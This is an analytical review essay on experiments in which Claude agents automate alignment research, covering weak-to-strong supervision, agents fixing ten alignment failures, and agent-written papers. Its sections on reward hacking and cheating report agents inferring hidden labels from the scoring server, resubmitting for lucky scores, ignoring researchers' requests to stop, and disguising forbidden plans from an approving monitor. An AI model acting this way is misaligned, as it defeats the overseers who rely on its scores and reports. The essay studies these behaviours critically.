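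Other research shows when the agent's assumption is likely to hold. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned addition from data with some wrong answers. At first they gave the right answers even to the wrongly labelled sums, and they memorised the wrong ones later. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports the same order in small networks. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the network still predicted the correct answer for 96% of those examples after five passes through the data. After 200 passes it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. A trial run could therefore separate structure from noise, but only if it was short. However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks trained on arithmetic tasks learned the wrong labels faster than the correct ones from the start. The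 researchers used the whole dataset for every update, which may have given the wrong labels more influence.

The agent's method might discard easy examples as noise. An older approach avoids this by using the small-loss hypothesis, which holds that examples whose loss stays low probably have correct labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts the history of this hypothesis. Researchers have tested it by adding known errors and trying to find them. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), a program that simply grouped examples by their loss found the errors with an F1 above 90%.

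Wen and colleagues give one score for the whole Epiplexity method, which also relabels the data and shows each pair of replies in both orders. Either of these steps might account for much of the 0.62. A good control would soften the same number of labels by the same amounts but choose the examples at random. If the score stayed the same, the fall in loss would be irrelevant.

Wen and colleagues report that the agents usually ran extensive ablations and removed most components that made no difference. Ablations show only which components affect the score, not why they work.

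### Different starting directions

The agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 had each received a different research direction from the researchers. The directions were short and vague. Clark quotes one in *Import AI 454* about combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model already knows without using labels). A second team of nine agents had no directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it made slower progress and reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline, or just under 0.69.

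To measure diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families, such as self-training or data filtering. They then calculated the entropy of the agents' choices at each moment:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working on a given family. H is 3.17 bits when nine agents all work on different families and 0 when they all work on the same one. Agents without directions quickly converged on a few families, especially self-training, while agents with directions stayed spread out.

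Each condition had only one team, and its nine agents read one another's findings, so their results were not independent and part of the difference in scores could be luck. Besides keeping the agents on different ideas, the directions may have helped by pointing some of them towards good ones. People chose the problem, built the datasets and designed the score as well as proposing the directions, though Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes proposing directions as the only meaningful role they played in the research.

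The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse. Many of the ideas clustered around self-training, and others sounded principled but failed in practice. That matches what Si and colleagues found when they had people carry out AI-written proposals.

The loss of diversity matters even more for explanations than for methods. Nine agents pursuing the same idea may still find a method that works, but they are unlikely to test that idea against a rival explanation of the result.

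### Diagnosing failed runs

Wen and colleagues made one observation during development that bears more directly on explaining training. They compared agents with evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters ideas and keeps the ones that score well. Evolutionary search uses only the final score, so it may discard a good idea if the run failed because the parameter updates became too large. An agent can read the training logs, notice the problem, change the settings and rerun the experiment.

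An agent that does this has made a causal claim about training and tested it. The test is not very specific, since a lower learning rate, for example, also changes how much the model learns overall, but the diagnosis could still fail it. Wen and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and did not confirm it at full scale. They give no figures for how often the agents' diagnoses were right, and nobody compared those diagnoses with human researchers' diagnoses.

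The researchers also noticed that agents did worse when told to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Without that instruction, the agents tended to test an idea's main assumption with a quick experiment that used little compute before running full training. If this pattern is reliable, the experiments in the agents' logs may test their hypotheses better than the final scores do.

### Transfer to new tasks and a production model

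The researchers took two methods from the chat dataset and tried them on mathematics and code. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves.

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Harmful |

The result in mathematics is strong evidence that the best method does more than exploit the chat test, because the agents had not developed the method on mathematics. On code, it recovered only half as much as on mathematics, but still about twice the human baseline.

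Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's answers before fine-tuning, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not test the explanation by varying the quality of those answers on a single task.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of helpful chat replies. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made this failure its main criticism. Anthropic's summary says, and The Decoder repeats, that the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the method that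 scored 0.97 would work on a production model.

EM Posterior can correct the teacher only if the student makes useful judgments before training. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences between replies were too weak for this. The researchers suspect this was because they had the model choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first. They also acknowledge that, more broadly, the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them.

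With a tested explanation of how strong the student's initial opinion must be for EM Posterior to work, the researchers could have checked whether Sonnet 4's was strong enough before running the trial.

### Reward hacking

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it used that answer and ignored the teacher. On the programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, or worked out which model had written each solution and used that model's record to help judge it. Others used the scoring server to infer some of the hidden labels, or tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.

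None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so the reported results should not depend on them.

Testing on different data of the same kind did not always expose methods that relied on patterns in the dataset. In mathematics and code, some of these methods also scored well on harder or differently sourced test questions, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues propose testing every method on entirely new datasets and having agents work on several kinds of data from the start. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later had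 agents work on several safety benchmarks at once.

### Similar experiments elsewhere

Anthropic released the code and data, but no independent team seems to have published a replication. The closest comparison is *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three tasks that Arcadia Impact's alignment team gave to groups of four to six Claude agents. Runs normally lasted about 16 hours, and the agents could see one another's work and their position on a leaderboard.

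Two of the tasks produced behaviour much like that in Anthropic's experiment. In one task, which was to teach a model artificial concepts, one agent abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries. In the other, which was to write an evidence-based blog post, all the agents ended up resubmitting almost the same text in the hope of a lucky grade. They mostly kept doing this after the researchers asked them to do proper research, apparently because their original instructions were to maximise the score.

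The third task was to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that it would survive further fine-tuning. The agents reached the highest possible score almost immediately, then designed harder tests and used them to improve their methods. Arcadia's team considers this its most successful run by far, and suggests that the agents did better research because they could no longer focus on raising the score. A second run, with one agent fewer, had similar results. But both runs used the same task, and harder tests may simply have been easy to invent for it. A fairer test would give agents two versions of the same task, one with a score they could still raise and one without.

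## Agents and researchers on ten alignment failures

Many of the agents' methods for weak-to-strong supervision relied on features of a single dataset. In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader study, in which agents tried to correct ten familiar kinds of bad behaviour. Their methods had to do well on several tests of each. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the ten and ran the same tests on them. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven. But the agents could learn from about 150 attempts at each problem, while the researchers never saw a score. The scores also measured how the trained models behaved, not whether anyone had correctly explained the misbehaviour.

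### How the agents worked

Chen and colleagues studied ten behaviours that they call alignment failures: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, hallucination (claims that a source does not support), concealing uncertainty, complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each failure, they chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that showed it often enough to leave room for improvement. They gave the agents three to five public benchmarks to improve on and kept another hidden.

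Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Before they started, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of it.
2. Each agent read the survey and the team's results so far, searched the web and chose a method.
3. It wrote a short paper on why the failure arises, how the method should correct it, and what data and settings it would use. The system froze this paper before training, so the agent could not adapt its reasoning to the result.
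4. One monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, or training text from the agent itself or from a larger model. Another checked that the paper matched the code.
5. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate program returned the scores without revealing any test questions. The agent posted them to a forum and began again with only its notes.

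These failures suit automation because benchmarks can show whether a fix works. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about research that is harder to check, where systematic errors may go unnoticed.

### Headroom closed

The main score is headroom closed, the share of the distance from a model's starting score to a perfect score that a method closes:

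headroom closed = (score after training − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

On one hallucination benchmark, for example, the target model initially scored 0.577. To close half the gap to a perfect score of 1, a method would have to raise this to about 0.79.

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. If a method closes 0.5 of the headroom on two benchmarks and 0.02 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.34, but the geometric mean is (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02)^(1/3) = 0.17. If the method fails to improve one benchmark, the researchers count the whole score as zero. This scoring makes it hard to do well by exploiting a single test, but it also disadvantages anyone who can't see which benchmark is lowering their score.

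### Tests the agents had not optimised for

The share of the headroom that the agents' winning methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some hidden benchmarks were very different from the visible ones, such as the one for prompt injection, which moved to a setting where the model uses tools. Others were closer, such as the one for power seeking, which used other games from the same collection. The improvements also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

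The cleanest test was Petri, an open-source auditing tool that the researchers had not used to choose the winning methods. In Petri, an auditor model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge rates the worst moment of each conversation from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. The winning methods made the models safer on almost every failure and length of conversation.

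For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods from the same runs. Lower scores are safer:

| | Untrained model | Among the worst methods | Bottom tenth | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The winning deception method closed 82% of the headroom on its benchmarks but only 28% in the audit, where it gained 1.8 of the 6.5 points between the untrained model and the best possible score. For prompt injection, the figures were 79% on the benchmarks and 86% in the audit. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but much of the deception method's improvement seems specific to the benchmarks.

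Methods in the middle of the ranking also did about as well in the audits as the winners. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or the small models may have been close to their limits. Chen and colleagues add that four methods per failure are too few to rule out a slow, steady improvement. In any case, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that the agent behind the method understood the failure better.

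Using several benchmarks helped. When a team worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom there, but only 2.0% on one of the usual benchmarks and −11.9% on another. The same method closed 69.4% on the benchmark that the main study kept hidden, so a fix can pass a single hidden test and still fail elsewhere.

### The cost in other abilities

A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so the researchers tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They disqualified a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by up to roughly 11 to 13 points without being disqualified.

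The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten winning models. For five of the failures, including deception and jailbreaks, it fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The model trained with the winning method for reward hacking also scored 10 points lower in mathematics. Each of these drops could be due to chance on its own, but it is hard to explain by chance why instruction following fell in all ten models.

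Anthropic's public summary therefore overstates the result when it says the agents improved all ten behaviours "without degrading capabilities". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a version of the same paper with a more cautious title, says the methods "largely" preserve capability. Its appendix adds that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but cannot show that nothing has changed.

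Repeated attempts probably made this worse. The agents learned after each attempt whether it had passed, so they could push their methods right up to the limit. Something similar happened when twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their best valid method scored 21.6 out of 100 and only just passed the check that the model would still answer harmless requests. Another method scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model too reluctant to answer them.

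### Thirty human ideas

The 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each chose the failure they felt most confident about and had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal. Chen and colleagues then implemented the 30 accepted ideas and ran the training three times for each.

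| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea that passed the capability check | Higher-scoring human idea that failed it | Agents' best method | Hours until the agents were ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | 6 | 51% | 68% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2% | 15% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | | 60% | 6.7 |
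| Power seeking | 1 | None passed | 23% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | | 26% | 7.4 |

Anthropic describes the best deception method as 20% better than the best human proposal. The 20% figure matches 82% against 68%, so the human proposal in that comparison is one that failed the capability check. The method is about 60% better than the best human proposal that passed.

Five agents working at once needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, a total of 32 agent-hours. At the study's rate of about $4 per agent-hour, this cost around $130 in model use, plus the computing hardware. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a single human idea could cost up to $1,200.

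But a low human score is weak evidence of a poor idea. A method could score zero because it was useless, because it helped on every benchmark except one, or because it slightly exceeded the permitted loss of ability. An agent would have seen which of these had happened and tried again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had more time and better incentives to develop strong ideas.

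Reward hacking is an exception, because repeated attempts can't explain the agents' early lead. The agents had a valid method with a positive score almost immediately, while all five human ideas scored zero.

### The best of 150 attempts

As in the weak-to-strong experiment, making more attempts also raises the best score by luck. Suppose all the methods are equally good and each measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest of 150 measured scores will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true score, and the highest of six about 1.3.

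How much this matters depends on how large the noise is. Imagine a method that raises a model's score from 50% to 80% on each of four 200-question benchmarks, closing 60% of the headroom. Chance differences in which questions are on the tests would typically move that figure by about three points. The best of 150 equally good methods would therefore appear to close about 67% or 68%. Randomness in training would add to the noise.

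That is too little to explain most of the leads in the table, though it could explain much of the 14-point lead on sycophancy. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% on average over several runs, so the result in the table was not one lucky run. However, the figure for each run was also taken from its best attempt, so averaging them does not remove the bias.

Most of the advantage the agents gained from making 150 attempts is probably real improvement. They could repair a method that failed on one benchmark, find better settings and build on one another's code. To test how much the original idea mattered, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, one from each human proposal, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

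With the same opportunity to iterate, runs that began with the human ideas did about as well as the agents' own runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may therefore no longer need specific guidance from experienced researchers. But the result also suggests that the human ideas were better than their scores in the table. It is hard to know how much those ideas contributed, because the agents were free to abandon them after a fair trial. All the agents had also read a survey of human research, so no run was free of human ideas.

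Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. On jailbreaks, these teams initially explored more kinds of method than teams sharing one idea (an entropy of 1.9 bits versus 1.5, out of a maximum of 3). The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams later fell to about 0.4 bits. In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, different starting directions had kept the agents' methods diverse and came with better results.

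### Two proposals for the same failure

For deception, the best human proposal and the agents' winning method are very similar. The target model, Gemma-2-2B, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may give a wrong answer if a user offers it $200 to say what they want to hear, or asks it to continue a text that names Sydney as the capital.

| | Human researcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|
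| Diagnosis | The model knows the truth, but pressure or a false premise stops it from saying so | The same |
| Answers used for training | The model's own answers to the plain question, after a short instruction to be honest | The model's own answers to the plain question |
| Distinctive step | Find the prompts on which the model actually gives in, and train mainly on those | Pair texts containing a false statement with texts containing a true one, and train the model to correct only the false ones |
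| Protection against overcorrection | Include prompts in which the pressure favours the truth | Include harmless formatting instructions that the model must obey |
| Protection of other abilities | Move the parameters part of the way back if the capability check fails | Leave the layers thought to store facts unchanged |
| Training examples | About 1,000 | 2,000 to 2,600 |

Both proposals draw on the same 2024 paper about training models to answer consistently, although the agent gives the wrong title and year. The human researcher provides better evidence for the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment on the same model, copying internal activity from a neutral prompt into one that pressured the model raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. This is causal evidence that the model still has the right answer available when it gives the wrong one. The experiment does not explain why training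 produced a model that gives in, and neither proposal addresses that question.

The agent argues that its method must teach the model to respond to truth, because the paired texts differ only in whether the statement is true. But the false statements came from fixed lists of only 50 facts, so the model might instead memorise which statements to correct. The 82% score doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the pairing matters. Testing the model on false statements about other facts would help to settle the first question, and training it without the true half of each pair would settle the second.

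The human proposal describes its settings as starting values to tune. In the main comparison, nobody tuned them.

### What the agents learned about causes

One of the four survey agents looked specifically for published work on why each failure arises, including its causes in training, and every short paper had to give a reason for the failure. The study therefore produced 1,601 written diagnoses, but nobody scored them. The papers made no numerical predictions, so even a very poor result would not be clear evidence against a paper's diagnosis.

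Freezing the papers did prevent the common fault of inventing a reason after seeing the result. The same procedure could have tested the agents' explanations if they had also been required to predict which benchmarks would improve and which would not.

The agents mostly refined known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following 2023 work by Jerry Wei and colleagues. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents started with imitation and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it scored better.

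The survey may have been important to their success. With no internet access, a team that had the survey closed 29.4% of the headroom on sycophancy, compared with 20.7% for a team without the survey. But each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than the gap between these two figures.

#### Changing the objective and the data

The most informative experiment on why the methods worked came from the human researchers. They repeated the search on sycophancy several times, each time restricting what the agents could change:

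| What the agents could use | Best headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Any objective and any permitted data | 26.4% |
| Imitation plus self-distillation, with any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Imitation only, with unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Imitation only, with any permitted data | 4.5% |

Imitation means training the model to reproduce example answers. Self-distillation instead trains it to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to every possible next token. The copy might, for example, see the question without the user's pressure. The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence:

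KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give each token, and the sum is over all tokens. It is zero only when p and q are equal for every token.

Letting the agents invent data made no visible difference while they could only use imitation. Adding self-distillation raised the best score about fourfold. Most of the remaining gap probably came from activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The agents used steering to make the frozen copy less sycophantic, then trained the model to match that copy.

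Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective mattered more than the data. The evidence for this case is fairly good, but it covers one failure in one small model, with one run for each restriction and no hidden test. The geometric mean also exaggerates the difference. All four winning methods closed at least 37% of the headroom on one sycophancy benchmark, but the two imitation-only methods closed less than 2% on another, ELEPHANT, which pulled their overall scores down.

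According to one of the sample papers, models give in to users because post-training rewarded agreement, and imitation fails to cure this because it never makes the bad answer less likely. The experiment's poor results for imitation fit the claim about imitation, but they do not test whether rewarding agreement caused the sycophancy. To test that, someone would have to change how strongly the original post-training rewarded agreement and see whether sycophancy changed with it.

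#### Hypotheses about what triggers a failure

An earlier agent used hypotheses more systematically. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described a system that starts from one example of bad behaviour and proposes which features of the request caused it. It then writes 20 harmful requests with those features and 20 similar harmless ones, measures how often the model fails, and uses the results to form the next hypothesis. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on the requests it has collected.

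On a public benchmark, this reduced sycophancy in Qwen-2.5-7B from 68% to 42%. It worked less well on Llama 3.1, which lost other abilities so easily that the agent used ordinary data for 85% of the training mixture. A3's hypotheses can be disproved by a test, unlike most of the diagnoses in the later study. However, they concern which requests trigger a failure in the finished model, not what in its training made it vulnerable.

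### Forcing the agents to be original

Since the agents drew so heavily on published work, Chen and colleagues also tried to make them rely on it less. They repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking, but allowed an agent to train a model only if a language model rated the agent's method above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The rating reflects how unlikely a researcher would be to think of the method, given the literature.

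| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the human idea | 36 | 41 |
| Surprise rating of the agents' usual winner | 39 | 42 |
| Surprise rating of the winner under the new rule | 64 | 66 |
| Headroom closed by the usual winner | 23% | 41% |
| Headroom closed by the winner under the new rule | 34% | 41% |

The agents could produce less obvious methods when they had to, and their scores did not fall. In the Petri audits, the surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one. The surprising method for sycophancy was worse than the usual one and barely better than no training, even though it had the higher benchmark score. One run for each failure is too few to show whether originality generally helps.

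Without this rule, human ideas were somewhat more original. Over all seven failures, they averaged 42 for surprise, compared with 33 for a matched sample of the agents' ideas and 36 for the agents' winning ideas. These ratings may be unreliable because all the judges were Claude models, and Gupta and Pruthi's work on copied research ideas showed that language models often fail to find the paper an idea was copied from.

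### Training a stronger model

Small open models differ greatly from the systems that developers most need to make safe. Chen and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not the method, and it had to reduce all ten failures without making any of them significantly worse.

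It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's audit score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%.

This result is more encouraging than the failed attempt to improve Claude Sonnet 4 with a weak-to-strong method. But the comparison with Anthropic's production training favours the agent, because Petri was used both to guide the search and to measure the result. The 65% is the best of many attempts to raise that score, while the production training had to serve many other purposes. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a real model might well undergo.

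For the same reasons, Anthropic's claim that the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure means little. If the ratio refers to training examples, the production procedure used more than 30 million, but many presumably taught behaviour that the ten audit scores don't cover. The study doesn't show that a developer could leave those examples out.

### Cheating

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had language models read all 1,601 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. The models flagged 39 of them, or 2.4%, for attempted cheating. Some involved more than one kind:

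- In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.
- In ten, it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark.
- In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved methods.

One agent justified resubmitting its method by calling the score "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It was right about the statistics. One of the 39 resubmissions reached the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, but none became a winning method.

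The 2.4% includes only the attempts the models detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the models caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but the study gives no estimate of how many they missed.

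## Open research questions graded by experts

The agents in Anthropic's two experiments always had a score to improve. Someone who asks why training produced a behaviour usually doesn't have one. They must decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle them and when to abandon an idea. Agents have now attempted whole projects of this kind. Anonymous conference reviewers assessed some of the resulting papers, and researchers who had already spent months on the same question assessed others.

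### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, led the development of systems that write whole research papers. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), Chris Lu and colleagues gave a language model a small working program for each research topic. The model proposed ideas, changed the program, ran it, wrote up the results and passed the manuscript to another language model for review. One topic was grokking, in which a model suddenly generalises late in training, and which was also among FIRE-Bench's extra tasks.

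The system wrote hundreds of papers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) mentions one, "Grokking Through Compression", which proposed tracking a network's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could reproduce it. A general rule can be described by a shorter program than a memorised list of answers, so the complexity should fall when the network starts to generalise.

Nobody can calculate this length exactly. As a crude substitute, the system counted the parameters above a small threshold, and found that the count correlated with grokking. This doesn't show that compression causes grokking, because experiments on grokking often penalise large parameter values, and that penalty could produce both changes. To test for causation, researchers could compress the network at different times, for example by deleting small parameters early, and check whether the time when generalisation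 starts also changes. Lu and colleagues thought the idea was interesting but poorly executed.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of the system that no longer needs a starting program written by people. It explores variations of an experiment as branches of a tree and continues from the code that works best. The researchers hoped this would make its experiments less short-sighted than the first system's. They submitted three of its papers for blind review at a workshop of the ICLR 2025 conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

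That paper reported that a training penalty meant to help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts did not do so on simple arithmetic expressions. Yamada and colleagues checked the work and found that the paper was unclear about which internal states the penalty applied to, and that some test examples also appeared in the training data. The overlap is the more serious fault, because examples that a network can answer from memory don't test whether it can handle new combinations.

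### What an acceptance is worth

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 10% of that year's submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the review process.

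These two figures are compatible because each committee accepts only a minority of papers. If each accepts 23 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 23, then each has accepted 11 or 12 papers that the other rejected, which is about half its list. Two committees choosing at random would disagree on about 35 papers (2 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.35). Real committees do better than that, but many of their decisions still depend on luck. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that luck would matter even more at a more selective conference.

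Yamada and colleagues disclosed all three submissions, but one success in three could easily be luck if mediocre papers often pass workshop review.

Reviewers also rarely have time to look for hidden faults. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. As the number of submissions has grown, conferences have found it harder to match papers with reviewers who know the subject. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, considers peer review an unreliable measure of a paper's quality, especially in AI, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report.

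The company Intology reported a more impressive success in 2025, when its AI system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. The paper presented a method for bypassing models' safety training, so its acceptance is little evidence that Zochi can explain the effects of training.

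### Shadow evaluations

Kapoor, Peter Kirgis and their colleagues developed a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't remember or look up the findings. The paper's authors then grade its answer as they would grade a conference submission. Unlike in a rediscovery test, the agent can get credit for a good answer that differs from the paper's.

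Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether a model's personality traits correspond to directions in its parameters. Researchers can find such a direction by fine-tuning a model to be more cheerful, for example, and subtracting the original parameters from the new ones. They can then strengthen the direction, weaken it or combine it with others. The agent had to find a way to shift traits, show whether they were independent of one another, and test whether they affected some behaviour it had not trained directly. The last task is close to explaining why training produces a behaviour.

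The other paper is about prior-fitted networks, which make predictions from tables. Such a network reads labelled rows together with new, unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels without further training. Its accuracy may fall without warning if the new rows come from a different population. Without the correct labels for the new rows, the agent had to design a detector that flags drops in accuracy but ignores harmless changes in the data. It also had to explain why the detector depended on how these networks work, and why the same idea would fail or do worse on other kinds of model.

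Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Besides the $3,000 for model use, the persona agent had $500 for computing hardware and the detector agent had $100. They could delegate work to subagents, one of which reviewed the finished paper without seeing anything else. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The deadline was later extended from five days to six.

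The original authors rejected both papers:

| | Persona paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

### Six days on the detector

The detector agent's run shows how a reasonable start led to the lowest possible grade.

| Hours after the start | What happened |
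|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | The agent considered six approaches and dropped each after small tests. It committed to a paper with a negative result. |
| Second day | It finished exploring, after a subagent had twice refused to approve the exploration as sufficient. |
| Up to 116 | Four rented GPU machines kept crashing, and the agent traced this to a missing directory. It then took its draft through ten rounds of review and revision, all ending in "weak reject". A test on a second network seemed to reverse the negative result, until the agent found an error in the statistics. |
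| 116.5 | It declared the work finished. |
| 119 | Kirgis and colleagues gave it another 24 hours. |
| 142 | It submitted the final version with 59% of its model budget unspent. |

After the first 14 hours, with more than 100 still to go, the agent never changed its basic approach.

Viet Nguyen, the original paper's lead author, objected to the agent's conclusion that no signal from inside the network could help, calling it a "proof by example" fallacy. He did not dispute the agent's failed tests of signals such as the network's attention to the labelled rows, and he knew from his own work that these signals don't help.

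Six failures prove little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one in five possible signals works, and the agent picks six at random. Even with perfect tests, all six would fail 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If each test had only a 30% chance of detecting a working signal, all six would fail 69% of the time (0.94⁶).

The agent also recommended a simple detector based on the network's confidence in its answers. The paper describes this detector in two conflicting ways. Nguyen recognised one version as an existing method and the other as part of one. On artificial changes to the data, the detector beat two published ones, with an AUROC of 0.76. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. On real changes, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.60, and the agent did not compare it with the published detectors there.

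### Training on style alone

The persona agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. It stopped after five hours, when the first method had given some positive results, and did not explore the other two. It had aimed to show that training a trait would also change untrained behaviour, but gave this up after an early test found no effect. It then used far more computing power to repeat the negative finding on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3. Later it compared its method with steering a model's internal activity, giving both the same training budget. Changing the parameters worked no better than steering, so the agent's main claim failed.

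David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the original authors, found several of the agent's choices hard to justify. The agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a clear reason for choosing them, and its results did not extend to a set of ten. It measured a trait mainly by counting words from a fixed list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so this score can rise without any wider change in personality. The agent also compared its directions with random ones, but not with the direction that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

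One result did interest Africa. The agent found that training on only the style of a misaligned model did not cause emergent misalignment. As far as he knew, nobody had published this result.

If the result is right, it counts against a simple version of the persona explanation, in which training a model on anything typical of a villain is enough to make it act like one. A defender could reply that a way of speaking is much weaker evidence of bad character than a deliberately harmful answer.

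But the result may well be wrong. The agent never produced emergent misalignment, and Africa largely blames the small training datasets, some of which the agent wrote itself. The agent's reviewing subagent objected that the training text was benign in tone, so the lack of harmful behaviour afterwards was almost true by definition. The experiment needed a positive control, in which the agent fine-tuned the same models on a similar amount of harmful content. If that had produced emergent misalignment, its absence after training on style would mean much more.

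### Criticising a paper and improving it

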